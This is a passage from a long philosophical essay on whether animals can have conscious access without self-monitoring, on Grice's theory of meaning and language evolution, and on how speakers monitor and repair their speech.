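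This circuit responds to reliability, but it passes on only the estimate of 51.2 millimetres. The animal could use that estimate to choose a stick, remember it or signal its width to others, but it would have no way to tell a good estimate from a poor one. It would therefore have access to the estimate without any self-monitoring it could use.

Shea and Frith agree that the brain combines sight and touch automatically. They also distinguish confidence from probability in general. A visual system can represent how probable it is that some dots are moving in each direction without representing how reliable its own processing is. But they think the workspace needs more than automatic weighting, because it combines items that the animal has never encountered together, so no specialised circuit could have learned how to weight them. They conclude that the confidence itself must be globally available.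 This doesn't quite follow, because the circuit in the example could average pulses from any two sources, provided that both used the same code. New combinations require a common format, but not a separate confidence signal that other processes can read.

Theorists disagree about whether real brains lose or keep the number of pulses. Dehaene and colleagues think that information about uncertainty is often lost on the way into the workspace. Shea and Frith hold that the workspace receives a compressed summary together with a level of confidence. In support, they cite a finding that people become worse at judging their own accuracy in a perceptual task while they are manipulating items in memory for an unrelated task, but not while they are merely holding items in memory. They also point out that the error-related negativity, the brain's quick response to a mistake, appears even when nobody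 has asked for a confidence judgement, provided the person consciously perceived the stimulus. It is weaker when working memory is busy.

These findings are reasonable evidence that human confidence depends on the workspace, but much weaker evidence that every item in every animal's workspace carries confidence. Macaques may be like people in this respect, since their uncertainty responses also suffer when they have a second task. But macaques pass most tests of self-monitoring, and the species that matter for the access-only thesis are those that fail them.

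Carruthers's explanation of why monkeys decline hard trials raises the same problem. As Comstock (2019) describes it in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, a monkey classifying a display as dense or sparse acts on whichever belief is much stronger. If the two beliefs are about equally strong, a "gatekeeper" mechanism blocks both, and the monkey hesitates. Justin Couchman and colleagues object that a mechanism that assesses the results of other processes and changes the animal's strategy is metacognition. Comstock disagrees, comparing the gatekeeper to the metal strips in a thermostat, which bend as a room warms although the thermostat isn't conscious of the temperature.

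If any internal response to reliability counts as self-monitoring, Couchman and colleagues are right, and very few animals will have access without it. A more useful test is whether the animal can use the information about reliability for many purposes, the same test that separates access from a reflex. By this test, a signal that only adjusts the weights in one circuit isn't self-monitoring, but one that also lets the animal decline a trial, look again or wait longer for a reward is.

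Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, drew a similar distinction. Their "system 1" metacognition controls processes within one individual, while "system 2" metacognition lets individuals share how sure they are and coordinate their actions. They accept that one process can represent a property of another implicitly and unconsciously. On this view, an animal that never tells others how sure it is has little use for broadcasting its confidence. In 2019, Shea and Frith, a co-author of the 2014 paper, made the stronger claim that the benefits of sharing confidence between people also apply to the systems within one mind.

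Brain studies fit the idea that confidence can begin as part of making a decision. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) cites work that found animals' confidence signals in parietal and orbitofrontal circuits, which support decisions about perception and value, rather than in the prefrontal mechanisms that higher-order theorists usually have in mind. Dehaene and colleagues likewise suggest that local circuits may compute the probability of success automatically, and that a brain may need additional circuits to extract and use this information. An animal with only the local circuits would be a good candidate for access without usable self-monitoring.

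### Telling perception from noise and imagination

Hakwan Lau, who co-wrote the 2017 review with Dehaene and Sid Kouider, has since given a different reason to think that access involves monitoring. It starts from the fact that neurons that normally respond to a face or a line also fire when nothing is there. Michel lists three causes in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*. Neurons fire spontaneously, sometimes as fast as they do for a real stimulus. Visual areas stay active while someone remembers an object that is no longer there. Expecting to see something can activate the brain's representation of it before it appears. An animal that treated all of these signals as real would keep reacting to things that weren't there.

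Lau therefore proposes that a mechanism between perception and belief, called the discriminator, sorts signals that reflect the world from those the brain has generated itself. The most important cue is probably how far a signal exceeds the usual level of noise, but there are others. For example, a signal that changes with the animal's intentions is more likely to come from imagination. The discriminator's output combines a pointer to the signal's location in the brain, which does not copy the signal's content, with an assessment of whether the signal currently reflects the world. Michel classes this output as a higher-order representation because it is about one of the brain's own states.

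This theory could explain blindsight. Suppose that noise in the visual system normally averages 10 units and a light produces 20, so the discriminator accepts anything above 15. Brain damage then reduces the noise to 2 and the response to a light to 12. The light stands out from the noise as much as before, but the response no longer reaches 15. If the discriminator hasn't adjusted to the lower noise, it will reject the light, even though the signal is good enough to guide a movement. The monkeys that located lights in the impaired half of their visual field, but classed them as blanks, may have had this problem.

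However, this explanation needs only a fixed cutoff. The ignition model of the monkeys that missed faint circles also has a threshold, and nothing in that model represents how reliable a signal is. A cutoff works less well for imagination, because an imagined object and a real one could produce signals of similar strength. An animal that uses its visual system to imagine or remember scenes needs another way to distinguish them from what it sees. Macaques seem to have one, since both Michel and Dehaene et al. cite recordings in which prefrontal neurons distinguished an item a monkey was seeing from the same item held in memory.

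If Lau is right, no animal can have access to what it perceives without at least this much monitoring. The 2017 review itself lists reality monitoring as a form of self-monitoring, which makes it harder to argue that access and self-monitoring are independent. But the discriminator might work like a spam filter, which scores each email but shows the reader only the messages that got through, without their scores. Michel suggests that explicit confidence judgements may have arisen when the brain reused some of the discriminator's computations, but calls this idea speculative. An animal without that later development could tell a real snake from a remembered one, but be unable to tell a clear view from a poor one when deciding whether to take a test.

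### Sending information where it is needed

Dehaene and Naccache give a third argument in their 2026 commentary on findings about language models. They write that to route information flexibly and appropriately, a system "must maintain a model of its own capacity". They say this involves judging whether its own states are likely to achieve a goal, detecting errors, and representing what it does and doesn't know.

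This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 claim by Dehaene and colleagues that the two capacities are orthogonal. They treated self-monitoring as something that improves the workspace. A child doing mental arithmetic, for example, can compare methods such as counting, adding or remembering the answer, and pick the most suitable one. The 2026 commentary makes self-monitoring sound like a requirement. Yet it also describes a language model as having a workspace but apparently no self-monitoring before it is trained to be an assistant. The two statements are compatible only if "must" means that routing works badly without self-monitoring, rather than that it can't happen.

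The weaker reading is also more plausible. A receptionist can transfer calls using a list of which department handles what, without knowing whether those departments do their jobs well. The receptionist is using a model of the organisation but not monitoring it. In the same way, a thirsty elephant's brain might have learned to pass information about thirst to its memory for places. This would be less adaptable than a system that detected when the memory had become unreliable, but it could still support many different actions.

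Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, tested whether information can be available without self-monitoring in simple artificial agents. Some agents had a workspace with four slots, whose contents influenced their actions. Others also had a self-model, which received a summary of the workspace along with the agent's intended actions. When Phua disabled the self-model, the agents' confidence no longer matched their accuracy, but they did the task almost as well as before. The change in confidence is unsurprising, because the part of the agent that judged confidence depended on the self-model. The task performance is more informative, because it shows that a workspace can guide action without a self-model.

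Phua also found that internal noise easily disrupted the agents with only a workspace, because the workspace amplified the noise as it spread information. This is roughly what one would expect from Shea and Frith's argument. But the agents built with a self-model coped well with the noise even when the self-model was switched off, so their robustness was not simply due to self-monitoring. Such small agents can't show what evolution has produced, but they are some evidence that a workspace without monitoring is possible.

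### What this means for experience and moral standing

Whether an animal with access to information but no usable self-monitoring would feel anything depends on what makes a mental state conscious. This matters because many people think we have moral obligations to animals that can suffer, and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people kill trillions of animals a year for food, research and other purposes.

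First-order theorists think that felt experience requires only the right kind of representation of the world or the body. Fred Dretske held that an experience is conscious because it makes the animal aware of something, not because the animal is aware of the experience. Michael Tye held that a sensory state is felt if it has the right kind of content and is poised to affect what the animal believes and wants. Being poised in this way is close to access. On these views, access can be enough for felt experience. An animal that cannot tell whether it remembers a colour could still feel pain if information about an injury is available to it in the right way, and its failure in an opt-out test would have no bearing on how we should treat it. People who don't accept a first-order theory can still treat access as evidence of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the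 way fever can be evidence of influenza, although the two are different things.

Higher-order theorists hold that a state is conscious only if the creature is in some way aware of being in it. For David Rosenthal, this means having a thought that one is in that state. Such a thought involves more than a confidence signal, as an example from Shea and Frith shows. We can say that John is uncertain, or that he is sure Tehran is Iran's capital. Both describe John's state of mind, but only the second includes what he believes, as a higher-order thought must. So even if everything in the workspace carries a level of confidence, it wouldn't follow that animals have the thoughts Rosenthal requires.

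Higher-order theories differ greatly in how many animals they count as having felt experiences. Rosenthal and Rocco Gennaro think that the higher-order thoughts required can be very simple, and Gennaro argues from the opt-out experiments that animals such as dolphins and monkeys have thoughts about themselves. On their view, many animals can suffer without anything like a human understanding of the mind. In early work, Carruthers set a much higher standard, on which an experience is felt only if it is available to a faculty that can think about experiences as such. Most animals seem to lack this faculty. Their pains would then not feel like anything, and the most familiar reason for moral concern about these animals would disappear. Critics have taken this result as a reason to reject the theory.

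Carruthers later abandoned the higher-order theory and identified felt experience with the contents of a global workspace. By 2019, he was arguing that there is no fact of the matter about whether most species are conscious, even when they have access to information, because our concept of felt experience comes from our own case and animal minds only partly resemble ours. If he is right, moral concern for animals has to rest on something else, such as what they want or need.

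Lau's theory falls between these extremes, since it requires a discriminator but not a concept of experience. According to Closer To Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory*, Lau accepts that some animals may not be conscious. In Brain Science's *Excerpt from BS 196 with Hakwan Lau*, the podcast's host objects that the theory limits consciousness to a few mammals with the necessary brain circuits. The theory itself doesn't settle how many animals have moral standing on this basis, because a bird or an octopus might use different circuits to sort perception from imagination.

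These disagreements would matter less if, as Shea and Frith propose, everything in the workspace came with confidence. A workspace theory and a theory that required only confidence would then attribute experience to the same animals. They would differ on an animal whose brain weighted information automatically and then discarded the weights. *Learning to be conscious* (2019) cites Shea and Frith's proposal as one of several attempts to reconcile workspace and higher-order theories.

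Comstock argues that metacognition is always conscious, because people cannot think about their own thinking without being conscious of it, and doing so always involves some feeling, such as puzzlement or confidence. Comstock adds that nobody metacognises under general anaesthesia. This point is weak, because anaesthesia would also stop a typist from slowing down after an unnoticed error, and that response is unconscious. Comstock sets such cases aside by suggesting that unconscious monitoring is better described as ordinary cognition. This makes the claim largely a matter of definition, and it is still hard to tell whether a monkey that declines a test is monitoring consciously. If it is, then on Comstock's account it has experiences, and so a claim to moral concern. Failing to metacognise would not rule out that claim, since Comstock holds that people, too, are usually conscious without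 metacognising.

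## The argument that meaning something requires thoughts about thoughts

Defenders of the language thesis have to identify something about language that requires self-monitoring. One influential argument is that to mean something, speakers must have thoughts about thoughts, which many philosophers and psychologists believe most animals lack.

### Grice's analysis

The argument comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, points out that spots mean measles only if the patient has measles, whereas three rings on the bell of a bus can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken. He calls the first kind of meaning natural and the second nonnatural. Another difference is that the conductor means something by ringing the bell, while nobody means anything by the spots.

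Intending to make someone believe something isn't enough for nonnatural meaning. Someone might leave another man's handkerchief at a murder scene to make a detective suspect that man, but they wouldn't mean anything by the handkerchief. It also isn't enough for the audience to recognise the intention. Herod shows Salome the head of John the Baptist, wanting her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants her to believe it, but the head would convince her whatever she thought about his intentions.

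Grice imagines showing a husband either a photograph or a drawing of his wife with a man who is being too familiar with her. The photograph would make the husband suspicious even if he came across it by accident, but the drawing would do so only if he thought someone had drawn it to tell him something. Grice concludes that people mean something when they intend to produce an effect in an audience "by means of the recognition of this intention".

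Wine glasses provide a more everyday example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Communication* (2024) uses. A dinner guest with an empty glass could quietly move it to where the host will see it. Or the guest could catch the host's eye and tilt the glass. Only the guest who tilts the glass is communicating in Grice's sense, because only that guest wants the host to recognise the attempt. Suppose the message is simply that the glass is empty. To understand the gesture fully, the host must then have a thought with four levels:

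- Fourth level: the guest intends
- Third level: that the host believe
- Second level: that the guest intends
- First level: that the host believe
- Message: that the glass is empty.

*Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development*, by Moore, describes the same structure for someone who points at the ground to show where to dig for tubers. Each level represents a mental state, so the whole thought is a fourth-order metarepresentation. The guest needs only three levels, because having the outermost intention doesn't require thinking about it. If the guest is asking for a refill rather than giving information, there is no innermost belief, so the host needs three levels and the guest needs two.

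### From meaning to language

Grice's analysis leads to a conclusion about language in a few steps.

1. To use language is to mean something by an utterance.
2. To mean something by an utterance, one must have a communicative intention, which is an intention to affect an audience partly by having it recognise that very intention.
3. To have a communicative intention, one must represent mental states.
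4. So a creature that cannot represent mental states cannot use language.

Grice later worried that communicative intentions were too sophisticated for a creature without language. This was awkward because he had hoped to explain what words mean by what people mean, and so needed intentions that didn't already depend on words.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson built a theory of conversation on Grice's idea. When someone asks "Can you pass me the sugar?", the literal question is about ability, and the listener has to work out that the speaker wants the sugar. Sperber and Wilson regard words as evidence of what a speaker intends, and propose that humans have a specialised mental module for interpreting it. Sperber (2000), in *Metarepresentations in an evolutionary perspective*, asks whether language or metarepresentation evolved first. According to Moore, Sperber favours metarepresentation because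 he thinks human communication relied on it before there was language.

Scott-Phillips's *Meaning in animal and human communication* draws the sharpest contrast with animals. Animal signals are natural codes, which work because a signal reliably goes with something in the world. Vervet monkeys, for example, give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and run up trees when they hear the leopard call. This works if callers tend to give the call when there is a leopard and listeners tend to climb when they hear it. Neither has to recognise an intention. Human languages are conventional codes. Scott-Phillips argues that communication by expressing and recognising intentions existed before them, and that they made it much more powerful. If so, a species could have a very large set of alarm calls without being any closer to language.

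Bar-On (2021), in *How to do things with nonwords*, points out that thoughts about thoughts about thoughts are structured much like sentences, with one part nested inside another. If the Gricean account is right, we have to explain how our ancestors came to have such thoughts before they had language, which may be as hard as explaining language itself. This is a good reason to check whether language needs such thoughts, though it doesn't show that the account is false.

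### Communication without Gricean intentions

The philosopher Ruth Millikan denies that meaning something requires thoughts about thoughts. She explains signals by their proper functions. Bar-On describes a signal's proper function as an effect that earlier instances of the signal had and that explains why creatures have kept producing it. The proper function of a bee's dance is to send other bees to nectar. The proper function of statements is to produce beliefs in hearers, and that of commands is to make hearers want to comply. On her account, speakers do not need to intend these effects, and hearers do not need to think about what speakers intend.

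Many animals might respond to signals in an even simpler way. Danón (2026), in *Animal Thought*, describes Millikan's idea of "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which represent how things are and direct the animal's behaviour at the same time. A monkey that responds to an alarm call with such a representation would not first form a belief about a leopard, let alone about the caller, and then decide what to do.

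Suppose a toddler says "milk" and gets some. On Millikan's account, the toddler can use the word properly without any thoughts about the parent's mind, because people keep saying "milk" partly for what it gets them. A follower of Grice could reply that the toddler doesn't yet mean anything by the word. But if toddlers' speech doesn't count as language for this reason alone, the first two premises become a matter of definition, and we could no longer use them to work out what a creature needs in order to learn words and combine them.

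Origgi and Sperber (2000), in *Evolution, communication, and the proper function of language*, borrow Millikan's general framework but reject this view of language. According to Bar-On, they object that it treats language as a code, when what people mean often goes well beyond their words, as with the request for sugar. Millikan accepts that hearers sometimes need to infer what an utterance means in context, but denies that they need to think about the speaker's intentions in basic cases. Origgi and Sperber's objection is good evidence that adult conversation often involves reading minds, but premise 2 requires much more because it applies to every case of meaning something.

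Bar-On looks for a position between Grice and Millikan, on which some animals attend to each other's states of mind when they communicate but don't form intentions about intentions. In *Origins of Meaning* (2013), Bar-On argued that animals can show their states of mind to others without intentionally telling them anything. For example, a chimpanzee that leaps away from a viper shows that it is afraid and what it is afraid of. Włodarczyk (2021), in *Limitations of Non-Gricean Approaches to the Evolution of Human Communicative Abilities*, objects that accounts like this explain what communicative behaviour is for but neglect the mechanisms behind it. Bar-On's 2021 version is less open to this objection, because on that version communication is a forerunner of language only if it depends on the animals recognising each other's attention, feelings or aims.

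### Children who talk before they pass the tests

Young children are a problem for the argument because they talk before they can pass the usual tests of understanding other minds. In the standard false-belief test, a child watches someone put an object in one place and leave. Someone else then moves the object, and the child has to predict where the first person will look for it. Children under four or five often choose the place where it really is. By that age, as Bar-On notes, they already use language in rather sophisticated ways.

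Thoughts with more levels are harder still. Moore cites an experiment by Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer in which six-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, could reason about beliefs about beliefs. In a 2006 study by Bethany Liddle and Daniel Nettle, children aged 10 and 11 did only slightly better than chance with three levels, and no better than chance with four. If understanding a remark required four levels of the kind these tests measure, most children in primary school couldn't follow a conversation.

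One reply is that the tests are harder than talking, because a child has to remember a story and answer a question about it. Infants do better when they don't have to say anything. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 15-month-olds seemed to understand a false belief in a test that required no speech. But understanding a false belief takes far fewer than four levels, and Moore knows of no evidence that children can manage four before they speak.

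Sperber and Wilson can say that their proposed module handles the levels automatically, much as people follow complicated grammar without being able to describe it. Moore objects that positing a module doesn't explain how it solves the problem. Positing one would also weaken the conclusion. If a child's module represents what a speaker intends, but the child can't use those representations to answer a simple question about someone's beliefs, they may not help the child think about his or her own mind either. The module would then be like a circuit that weights sight and touch by their reliability but passes on only the final estimate.

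Grice's analysis may also describe communication correctly without communicators having to represent what it describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to Daniel Dennett, and compares communicating in this way to catching a tennis ball without being able to represent the mathematics of its path. Grice, too, denied that his analysis filled conversation with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". If this view is right, premise 3 is false. People could behave as though they had nested intentions because evolution or experience had given them habits that achieve the same results.

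### A simpler communicative intention

Moore argues that communicators do have the intentions Grice described, but that having them takes much less thought than most of Grice's followers suppose. When the guest catches the host's eye and then tilts the glass, Moore would call the eye contact an act of address, which gets the host's attention, and the tilt a sign, which indicates what the guest wants. Addressing the sign to the host makes the communication overt. The guest therefore needs only two simple intentions, neither nested inside the other. The guest intends the host to attend and respond to the gesture, and intends the host to refill the glass.

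Moore arrives at this by asking what someone without language would have to do to get help. Suppose one of our ancestors finds a promising patch of ground, but a distant companion has the digging stick. Pointing at the ground fails if the companion isn't looking. Jumping up and down may attract attention, but doesn't show what response the ancestor wants, or from whom. Getting the companion's attention and then pointing solves both problems. Someone could learn to do this by understanding that a gesture works only if the right individual sees it, without thinking about what the companion believes about anyone's intentions.

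The innermost belief is also unnecessary. Donald Davidson and others have argued that having the concept of belief requires understanding that beliefs can be false, which would mean that many young children and animals lack the concept. Moore replies that a communicator can try to make someone see, attend to or turn towards something, rather than believe something. Chimpanzees seem able to track what others have seen, since low-ranking chimpanzees prefer to take food that a dominant one has not seen.

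The table shows how many levels of mental states the guest and the host need to represent on each account.

| Account | Guest | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Full Gricean intention, giving information | 3 | 4 |
| Full Gricean intention, making a request | 2 | 3 |
| Moore's simpler intentions, making a request | 0 | 1 for the address, then 1 for the sign |
| Millikan's account, in basic cases | 0 | 0 |

The zero for the guest on Moore's account is slightly generous, because intending the host to attend to a gesture is arguably already a thought about the host's mind. The guest can avoid such a thought only by thinking of attention as something visible, such as the direction of the host's eyes. Moore thinks this is enough in simple cases.

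Battich objects that this model is unstable, because it collapses into communication that isn't Gricean and doesn't fully explain how the more demanding kind could develop from it. The first point has some merit. The guest might have learned that tilting a glass works better after eye contact, just as knocking works better on a door than on a wall. It would then be hard to see why we should say that the guest intends the host to recognise an intention.

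But the argument about language faces a problem whether or not Battich is right. If Moore's simple communicators have communicative intentions, then such intentions require little or no metarepresentation. If they don't, then toddlers who communicate in the same way also lack them, even though they are learning to talk. Defenders of the argument would need to show that toddlers have the full, nested intentions.

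Moore thinks language may itself have made such intentions possible. Someone who can already think that another person saw something could use words to put one such thought inside another, as in "Ann saw that Ben saw the snake". On this view, people acquired language with simple communicative intentions and only later had thoughts with four levels. Mussavifard (2023), in *Metarepresenting in communication*, raises the related possibility that metarepresentation evolved for thinking about signals, which can be observed, and was only later used for other things.

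### What apes' gestures show

Great apes gesture to each other much as the guest does with the glass. Bar-On describes how a young chimpanzee that wants to play may slap the ground or throw something, and so draw another's attention to its playful face and posture. Michael Tomasello thinks the gesture directs attention to this display, which conveys what the chimpanzee wants. He notes that apes sometimes cover a fearful grimace with their hands, and takes this as evidence that they understand how displays affect others. Some researchers, however, deny that apes have any gestures that serve only to attract attention.

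Apes can also make and interpret requests. Orang-utans and bonobos have pointed to show an experimenter where to find a hidden tool that the experimenter needed to feed them. In a 2012 experiment by Shinya Yamamoto and colleagues, chimpanzees responded appropriately to another chimpanzee's begging gesture when they could see which tool it needed, although the gesture did not indicate the tool. Wild chimpanzees in Uganda adjust their alarm calls about a snake according to whether others have seen it or heard an earlier call. Researchers dispute whether the callers think about what others know or just monitor what others are paying attention to.

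In 2014, Catherine Hobaiter and Richard Byrne identified the meanings of many chimpanzee gestures by looking for deliberate gestures that regularly led to a result the gesturer seemed satisfied with. Scott-Phillips objects that this method shows only that the gestures are intentional. The guest who quietly moves the glass also acts intentionally and may be satisfied with the result. A gesture has meaning in Grice's sense only if it is overt, that is, if the gesturer wants its intention to be recognised.

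Moore takes the eye contact that often comes before an ape's gesture as a sign of overtness. Scott-Phillips (2015), in *Meaning in great ape communication*, replies that a pedestrian may make eye contact with a driver just to check that the driver is looking. A better test is whether apes can choose between overt and hidden communication. In an experiment, Gerlind Grosse, Scott-Phillips and Tomasello put children aged three and five in situations where they wanted to help an adult and knew how. If the adult didn't want help, children of both ages often hid their part in providing the information. Otherwise they communicated openly. Scott-Phillips knew of no comparable experiment on apes, or on infants who cannot yet speak.

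The three-year-olds succeeded even though most children of that age still fail the standard false-belief test. So either they understand more about minds than that test reveals, or telling overt from hidden communication takes less understanding than the full Gricean account suggests. The same two explanations would apply if an ape succeeded at the same task.

Scott-Phillips thinks infants are more likely than apes to communicate in Grice's sense, partly because infants grow up to do so. Apes also rarely point things out to each other, even in captivity. Tomasello adds that chimpanzees mostly make requests and seldom share information just to be helpful. This sets them apart from humans, but it isn't a good reason to deny that apes have communicative intentions, because Grice's analysis covers requests, such as a policeman's wave to stop a car, as well as statements.

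Whatever the answer, these studies are better evidence for access than most experiments on faint lights and remembered colours. A chimpanzee that picks out the tool another needs, or warns those that haven't seen a snake, is using what it perceives flexibly and with others in mind.

### Other minds and one's own

Even if every premise is true and speakers must represent mental states, it doesn't follow that they must monitor themselves. The mental states a speaker represents in a communicative intention are mostly the audience's, whereas self-monitoring concerns one's own.

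A tour guide could be very good at noticing what visitors don't know, choose words to suit them, and want them to recognise the attempt to inform them. The same guide might give wrong dates as confidently as right ones, with no sense of which are likely to be wrong. That would make them a poor guide, but nothing would be missing from their communicative intentions.

Recognising someone else's ignorance doesn't require thinking about one's own knowledge either. A chimpanzee that has seen a snake can take the snake's presence for granted and notice that a companion hasn't looked that way. It compares the companion's view with what it takes the world to be like. It doesn't also need to think that it knows about the snake, or to estimate how likely it is to have mistaken a stick for one.

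One level of a full Gricean intention is about the speaker's own mind. The guest wants the host to recognise what the guest intends, so the guest must represent that intention. If premise 3 is true in its full form, every speaker must have such a thought. But representing what one is trying to do is different from tracking how well one knows something. The guest can intend to tell the host that the glass is empty without any sense of how reliable that judgement is in a dim room.

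To get from Grice to the language thesis, we therefore need another premise that connects understanding others with monitoring oneself. Peter Carruthers provides one, holding that people know their own thoughts by turning their ability to read other minds on themselves. On his view, we interpret our own behaviour, circumstances, feelings and inner speech, just as we infer from a friend's hesitation that the friend is unsure. If this is right, anyone who can attribute beliefs to an audience already has most of what they need to attribute beliefs to themselves.

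But a creature may have an ability without being able to use it on itself. *Conversation and the evolution of metacognition* considers the idea that people interpret themselves in largely the same way as they interpret others, and assumes that great apes share at least a basic ability to read minds. It argues that this ability had to change substantially before our ancestors could usefully apply it to themselves, and that the change was probably driven by the demands of conversation, such as noticing and repairing misunderstandings. On this account, a creature could understand others fairly well while having little insight into itself.

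The rival view is that the two capacities are separate. In 2003, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed that people detect their own beliefs with a dedicated mechanism, which takes a belief such as "it is raining" and produces the belief "I believe that it is raining". Someone could then lose the ability to read other people's minds and still know their own, or the reverse. *Informational communication and metacognition* separates the capacities at a lower level. It suggests that the feelings animals use to regulate perception and memory came to regulate their signals too, for example by helping them detect signalling errors or balance clarity against urgency. Regulating signals this way doesn't involve thinking about an audience's mind, and even in human conversation only some goals require taking the other person's point of view.

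In the study of autistic and non-autistic adults, skill at understanding others correlated with skill at judging one's own confidence, but not with success at opting out of hard trials. Carruthers's view may therefore be right about declarative metacognition, while procedural metacognition may work independently of the ability to understand others. If so, the argument from Grice could show at most that speakers need declarative metacognition.

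That would be the hardest version of the language thesis to defend, because children who can't yet grasp that someone else has a false belief can already talk. If people understand their own beliefs with the same abilities they use to understand others', these children should also struggle with the thought that their own beliefs might be false. Anyone who relies on Carruthers to complete the argument has to hold either that two- and three-year-olds understand false beliefs in a way the standard test misses, or that what they speak is not yet language in the relevant sense.

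## The argument that speakers must check and correct themselves

Grice's argument connects language to self-monitoring only indirectly, through the understanding of other people's minds. A more direct defence of the language thesis starts from the fact that speakers practise their words, catch their slips, and check that listeners have followed. How far this supports the thesis depends on whether language could exist without these activities, and on which grade of self-monitoring they require.

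### Practice before words

In *Key cognitive preconditions for the evolution of language* (2016), the psychologist Merlin Donald argues that our ancestors had to monitor themselves before they could invent words.

1. A language is a hierarchy of skills, such as producing each word quickly and recognisably, and people have to learn these skills.
2. Refining a skill takes practice, so the ability to practise must be older than language.
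3. To practise, one has to compare one's attempts with the result one wants.
4. So self-monitoring had to exist before words did.

Donald calls this kind of practice a review-rehearsal loop. Someone learning to make a stone hand axe recalls the last attempt in some detail, repeats it with a change, and judges whether the result is closer to the ideal. This takes deliberate recall as well as self-monitoring. According to Donald, other primates do not rehearse skills. Bonobos that have learned from people to break stones for a cutting edge don't try to improve their technique, and gibbons that throw stones in territorial fights never practise throwing. Flint hand axes from about 1.6 million years ago suggest that *Homo erectus* did practise, long before any evidence of full language.

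The archaeology fits the argument but can't establish it, because an ability can come before language without being necessary for it, as walking upright did. The argument therefore depends on its second and third steps. It is plausible that a new word would not last unless people could produce recognisably the same sound again, and that something in them must correct the sound when it drifts. But this correction may be much simpler than what a toolmaker does.

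Songbirds show how simple checking and correcting oneself can be. *Correctness is its own reward*, a 2025 paper, describes how young male zebra finches memorise an adult's song and then practise alone, with no outside reward, until they can copy it. Their brains also register mistakes. Kasdin, Duffy and Gadagkar (2025) report that when experimenters distort what a bird hears of its own song as it sings, certain dopamine neurons become less active after a distorted syllable and more active after an undistorted one.

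These neurons respond to how the song compares with what the bird expected. *How Practice Makes Perfect* (Simons Foundation, 2017) describes an experiment in which researchers distorted one syllable half the time and another 20% of the time. If an undistorted syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, the bird should expect an average of 0.5 from the first syllable and 0.8 from the second. When undistorted, the first syllable is then better than expected by 0.5 and the second by 0.2. The neurons did respond more strongly to the undistorted first syllable than to the undistorted second one.

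Such signals can change the song. When experimenters activated the dopamine neurons' connections each time a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, the bird began to sing it higher. Dopamine also helps to preserve a song the bird already knows. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, suppressed dopamine signalling at the start of song sequences in adult birds, and the songs gradually deteriorated. Learned vocal skills, including speech, may therefore need some internal signal to maintain them.

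If so, the third step of Donald's argument is true only for the lowest grade of self-monitoring. A finch rehearses and improves, but there is no evidence that it deliberately recalls earlier attempts or has any concept of a mistake. Finches have automatic error signals but don't talk, so those signals are not enough for language. But this doesn't show that language requires a higher grade of self-monitoring, because finches also lack words with meanings and sentences built from them, and either lack could explain why they don't have language.

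### How a speaker repairs a sentence

The best-known account of how people monitor their speech comes from the psycholinguist Willem Levelt. Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, analysed recordings of 53 Dutch speakers describing patterns of coloured dots so that a listener could draw them. In 2,809 descriptions, the speakers interrupted or corrected themselves 959 times. One of them said, in translation, "Go from left again to, uh ..., from pink again to blue". On Levelt's account, the repair happens like this:

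1. The speaker forms a message, that the route goes from the pink dot back to the blue one.
2. The system that puts messages into words supplies "left" instead of "pink".
3. The speaker continues for three more syllables, "again to". Meanwhile, the system that the speaker uses to understand other people interprets the speaker's own words.
4. A monitor compares this interpretation with the intended message. They don't match, so it sends an alarm to working memory, and the speaker becomes aware of the problem.
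5. The speaker stops and says "uh", which also warns the listener.
6. The speaker goes back one syllable to "from", replaces "left" with "pink", and continues with the same sentence structure.

Speakers can also catch an error before they hear it. Another of Levelt's speakers had only started to say "yellow" when they switched to "orange". Gauvin and Hartsuiker (2020), in *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*, report that hearing an error, recognising it and stopping should take at least 350 milliseconds, but that many interruptions come about 140 milliseconds after the error begins. Speakers must therefore be checking words they have planned as well as words they have said.

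Levelt's monitor checks whether the words fit the message and are well formed, but not whether the message is true. If a speaker misremembers a blue dot as pink and says "pink" as intended, the monitor will detect no error. Opt-out tests, by contrast, try to measure whether an animal can tell that its memory or perception is unreliable. Even if speakers need a monitor like Levelt's, a pigeon that can't tell whether it remembers a colour might still be able to have one.

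Some repairs involve more than matching words to a message. About 30% of the repairs in Levelt's collection replaced or expanded wording that was correct but not quite suitable. One speaker said "in the middle", then changed it to "in the middle of the paper", apparently because a listener might have thought of the middle of the pattern. To make such a repair, speakers need some sense of how their words could be misunderstood.

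Theorists disagree about how demanding the monitoring is. Roelofs, in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, defends Levelt's account and quotes his remark that people hardly ever correct themselves "without a touch of awareness". On this view, speech monitoring involves more than an automatic error signal, though a speaker could notice that a word is wrong without having a concept of error. Gauvin and Hartsuiker instead propose that monitoring relies on conflict, such as competition between two strongly active words. Such competition could indicate a problem without anything having to interpret the words. Detecting an error might then require little more than the signal that slows a typist after an unnoticed slip, though finding the right word is a further step.

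Whatever the mechanism, speakers often leave their errors uncorrected. Levelt checked every colour name against the patterns speakers were describing and found that they had corrected only 218 of 472 wrong names, or 46%. They corrected about 57% of the errors at the end of a phrase and as few as 15% of those earlier in it. The uncorrected sentences were inaccurate, but they were still Dutch sentences. A speaker can therefore produce a sentence without successfully monitoring it, though this doesn't show that a speaker could manage without ever monitoring their sentences.

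### Fluent speech with unnoticed errors

People with some forms of aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, come closer to speaking without monitoring themselves. Some speak fluently but use many invented words. Gauvin and Hartsuiker review studies of such patients who understood other people well but failed to monitor their own speech. A few could detect errors in someone else's speech but missed their own, so they had not simply forgotten how the words should sound.

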